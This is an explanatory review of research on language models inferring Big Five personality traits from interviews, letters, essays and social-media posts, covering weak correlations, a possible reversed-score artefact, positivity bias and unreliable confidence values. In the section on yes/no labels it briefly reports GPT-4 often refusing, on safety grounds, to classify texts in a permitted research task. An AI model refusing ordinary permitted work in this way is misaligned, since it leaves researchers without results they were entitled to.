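Wright and colleagues had their models fill in questionnaire items, but the evidence that this works better than asking for a trait score is weak. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier paper on 102 interviews, concludes that predicting BFI-10 items first "enhances accuracy". That conclusion is based on the gap between average scores, which doesn't show whether the right people scored high. Even by that measure the results are mixed,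 since GPT-4o mini's gap for conscientiousness grew from 0.16 to 0.48 points. In the larger benchmark, the models' item scores were as unrelated to self-reports as their trait scores.

The same paper compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Across the five traits, GPT-4o's correlations averaged 0.08 and GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.03. The larger model did only slightly better, although 102 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Size may matter more in other settings. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study of Chinese counselling sessions in which accuracy rose with model size, but a small model trained for the task beat one more than ten times as large.

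Limited variety among the participants could have lowered the correlation for openness, but not for the other traits. Correlations shrink when the people in a sample are alike, and the standard deviation of self-reports was only 0.63 for openness, compared with 1.09 to 1.30 for the other traits. For reference, extraversion had a standard deviation of 0.80 in Soto and John's internet sample.

What people talked about remains a plausible explanation. The follow-up paper favours it, contrasting its structured interviews with the unconstrained speech that Wright and colleagues collected. An experiment with 600 people, summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, provides better evidence. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and self-report was about 0.44 when the chatbot's task was to assess the user's personality, and lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The model was the same, so the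 difference must have come from the conversation.

Zhu and colleagues could test the effect of topic by having the models score each of the five answers separately. If the models predicted neuroticism better from the account of an ordinary day than from the account of a hardship, the hardship topic would be the likely cause of the poorer predictions.

### A high correlation that may not be about personality

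The follow-up study seems to show that the interviews contained plenty of information about personality after all. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 104 or so. They trained it twice with the same settings, and also trained a simpler model on embeddings of the transcripts.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, prompted | Embeddings | Fine-tuned, first run | Fine-tuned, second run |
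|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models need training on questionnaire scores before they can convert what they detect in a text into accurate scores. Chawota and colleagues had also found that zero-shot scoring did worst. But 0.72 from two questionnaire items is suspiciously high, given that Park and colleagues trained on data from over 66,000 Facebook users and reached 0.37 for the same trait.

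Sample size also had an unexpected effect. A smaller embedding model reached 0.58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people, but 0.48 after training on all 414 people in the training group. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this partly reflects a setting they did not tune. Even so, 82 people seem too few for a model to learn how conscientious people talk.

The data would be enough for a model to learn to tell firefighters from students, because the participants came from five studies and the interviewers asked firefighters about firefighting. If the groups differed in their average scores, a model could do well by recognising a person's group and predicting its average. The correlation between its predictions and the actual scores would then be the square root of the share of variation that lies between groups. With two groups of equal size, averages of 1.8 and 3.7 would produce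 a correlation of 0.7 in this sample, even if the model could not rank people within either group.

Differences of that size would be remarkable, but the self-reports do look odd on the two traits that the trained models predicted best. Participants averaged 2.74 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness. People normally rate themselves well above the midpoint on both traits. The Apache developers, for example, scored 3.7 for agreeableness.

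GPT-5-Mini's average error on the item "tends to be lazy" was 2.55 points. Answering 3 every time would never be off by more than 2 points, so the model and the participants must often have given nearly opposite answers. One possible cause is that the five studies stored their answers differently, so that some people's scores were reversed. If 62% of the sample had reversed conscientiousness scores, and the true scores averaged 4.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the pooled scores would have an average of 2.74 and a standard deviation of 1.33, close to the published figures of 2.74 and 1.30.

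Other combinations of real group differences could produce the same figures, so this match doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Publishing the averages and correlations for each of the five groups would settle the question. Until then, neither the 0.72 nor the weak zero-shot results for conscientiousness and agreeableness deserve much weight. Reversed scores would mix positive and negative correlations, which could hide a real one.

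The failures on extraversion and neuroticism are harder to dismiss, because the averages for those traits look normal. The paper on 102 interviews also found almost no agreement on either trait. Its participants were probably the firefighters, since 96 of them were men. If so, differences between groups would not have affected that result.

### Flattering scores in Czech letters

Unlike the main studies, *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) had people read the same texts as the model, though it used an older model, GPT-3.5. The researchers recruited 155 people chosen to resemble the Czech population in age, gender and education. Each wrote four letters of about 200 words: a job application, a note to a friend from a holiday, a complaint to the authorities and an apology to someone close. Each also took the 44-item BFI, and someone who knew them well filled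 it in about them.

After some training, two people without psychology degrees read all 620 letters and rated the writers. ChatGPT rated the same letters on the same scales, reading each one separately without knowing which came from the same person. Its errors were smaller than the human raters' on most traits. On agreeableness, its errors were also smaller than those made by the person who knew the writer.

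The agreeableness result sounds impressive, but ChatGPT owed it to the scale. Derner and colleagues converted the questionnaire scores to whole numbers from 0 to 4. Their published averages and counts imply that 10 people scored 1, 49 scored 2, 69 scored 3 and 27 scored 4. Answering 3 for everyone would have given an average error of

(10 × 2 + 49 × 1 + 69 × 0 + 27 × 1) / 155 = 0.62

ChatGPT's best prompt had an error of 0.67, and the acquaintance had an error of 0.74. A program that ignored the letters would have had a lower error than either.

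ChatGPT came close to being such a program. It gave most people favourable scores on most traits, which Derner and colleagues call a positivity bias. The next table shows how often it classified letters correctly for writers who were high or low on each trait. The ranges cover four versions of the prompt.

| Trait | Correct when the writer was high | Correct when the writer was low |
|---|---|---|
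| Extraversion | 70% to 87% | 0% to 8% |
| Agreeableness | 84% to 91% | 5% to 15% |
| Neuroticism | 6% to 31% | 31% to 59% |

ChatGPT labelled nearly every writer agreeable, so it identified nearly all of those who were. It almost never identified introverts. Derner and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from training on human feedback, which makes models favour positive or neutral content.

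Both the human raters and ChatGPT look worse when judged by correlations, most of which were low or non-significant. The letters probably revealed little, because people writing an apology or a job application have to sound considerate or keen. A few correlations exceeded 0.2, such as the one between apology letters and extraversion, but some of these may be due to chance, since five traits, four letters and four prompts produced 80 correlations.

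In tests by Derner and colleagues, ChatGPT's labels depended heavily on whether the instructions came before or after the letter. It correctly labelled 5% of the letters by writers high in openness when the instructions came first, and 64% when the same instructions came last. Anyone who compares applicants or groups has to use the same prompt throughout, because even improving the prompt halfway through a hiring round will change the scores.

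The bias is sometimes unfavourable to the writer. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated Facebook users as less conscientious and more neurotic than the users rated themselves. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani found that GPT-4o overestimated neuroticism in student essays. People who write down whatever is on their mind mention worries they would leave out of a job application. The direction of the error seems to depend on the text, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score won't remove it.

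### Confidence that does not track accuracy

GPT-4o's confidence values stayed fairly high even when Piastra and Catellani gave it too little text. A model whose confidence values dropped when it was guessing would be much more useful, even if it guessed often, because an employer could ignore the uncertain scores or ask for more text.

GPT-4o's confidence values were also misleading when the model had the full text. They were higher when it gave higher trait scores, so they partly measured how strongly a trait seemed to be present. When Piastra and Catellani kept only the scores with high confidence values, the errors became slightly larger. On tweets, the model gave high confidence values for openness even though its scores for that trait had no positive correlation with self-reports.

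A user could estimate the uncertainty in a person's scores by comparing results from different parts of their text, such as odd and even days of a diary. This would help show whether the scores depend on one conversation or event. Zhu and colleagues' results show that agreement between runs is too weak a check, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Piastra and Catellani also tried adding descriptions of the traits to the prompt, including all 44 BFI items in one version and 100 adjectives in another. Most of these descriptions barely changed accuracy. GPT-4o's training presumably already covered what extraversion means, and a longer definition could not add information about the writer.

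### Yes/no labels and lopsided predictions

Many computer scientists simplify the task by asking only whether someone has a trait or not. Di Cursi and colleagues took this approach when they tested GPT-4 and four small models that run on an ordinary computer (Phi-3, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) on student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. They tried both a short prompt and a long one that described the trait.

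No combination of model and prompt gave consistently reliable predictions. Openness and agreeableness were somewhat easier to detect than extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-4 often refused to answer on safety grounds, and the small models sometimes returned something other than the requested 0 or 1. The long prompt reduced the number of invalid answers, but it also made the models more likely to label a trait as present, probably because listing the signs of a trait such as neuroticism makes a model more likely to detect some.

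Overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias. In the Reddit data, 2,512 posts came from authors labelled as conscientious and 11,709 from authors who were not. A program that always answers "no" is right for

11,709 / 14,221 = 82%

of the posts and never finds a conscientious person. Di Cursi and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy for each group separately. This program would then score 100% for one group and 0% for the other, an average of 50%, which is what a coin toss would achieve.

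The test was harsh in some ways. Half of the Reddit posts had 25 words or fewer, and hardly anyone could judge a stranger's personality from one sentence. The short prompt also told the models to evaluate "the content of the text, not the person", while the correct answers described the person. If an unconscientious student wrote an essay about working hard, a model that followed this instruction would answer "yes" and be marked wrong.

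As with the résumés, a number would have been more informative than a yes/no label, because two people on the same side of the cut-off get the same label, however far apart they are.

### Newer models

The studies of diaries, interviews, letters and labels used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-5-Mini and various Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models. The companies behind most of these models have since released stronger ones, because new models come out faster than studies are published. For example, when Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* announced in November 2026 that chatbots can identify personality traits in texts, the models in the study included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5.

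No published study appears to have tested the current leading models on diaries or long interviews. The newest model with comparable results is GPT-5.4, which did well only on extraversion in Yang and Li's picture task. Newer models might be better at distinguishing the stress of a bad week from an anxious personality, but they can't recover information that the speaker never gave. It is unclear whether the older models were limited more by failing to make that distinction or by missing information.

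A fairly cheap experiment could show why the two studies' results differ. Researchers could have the seven models from the diary study read the 518 interviews, with the same prompts and averaging, and have GPT-5-Mini read the diaries. If the scores were good on the diaries and bad on the interviews whichever model was used, the difference would come from the text or the questionnaire data. Testing a current model on both would show how much the last year of progress helps with this task.
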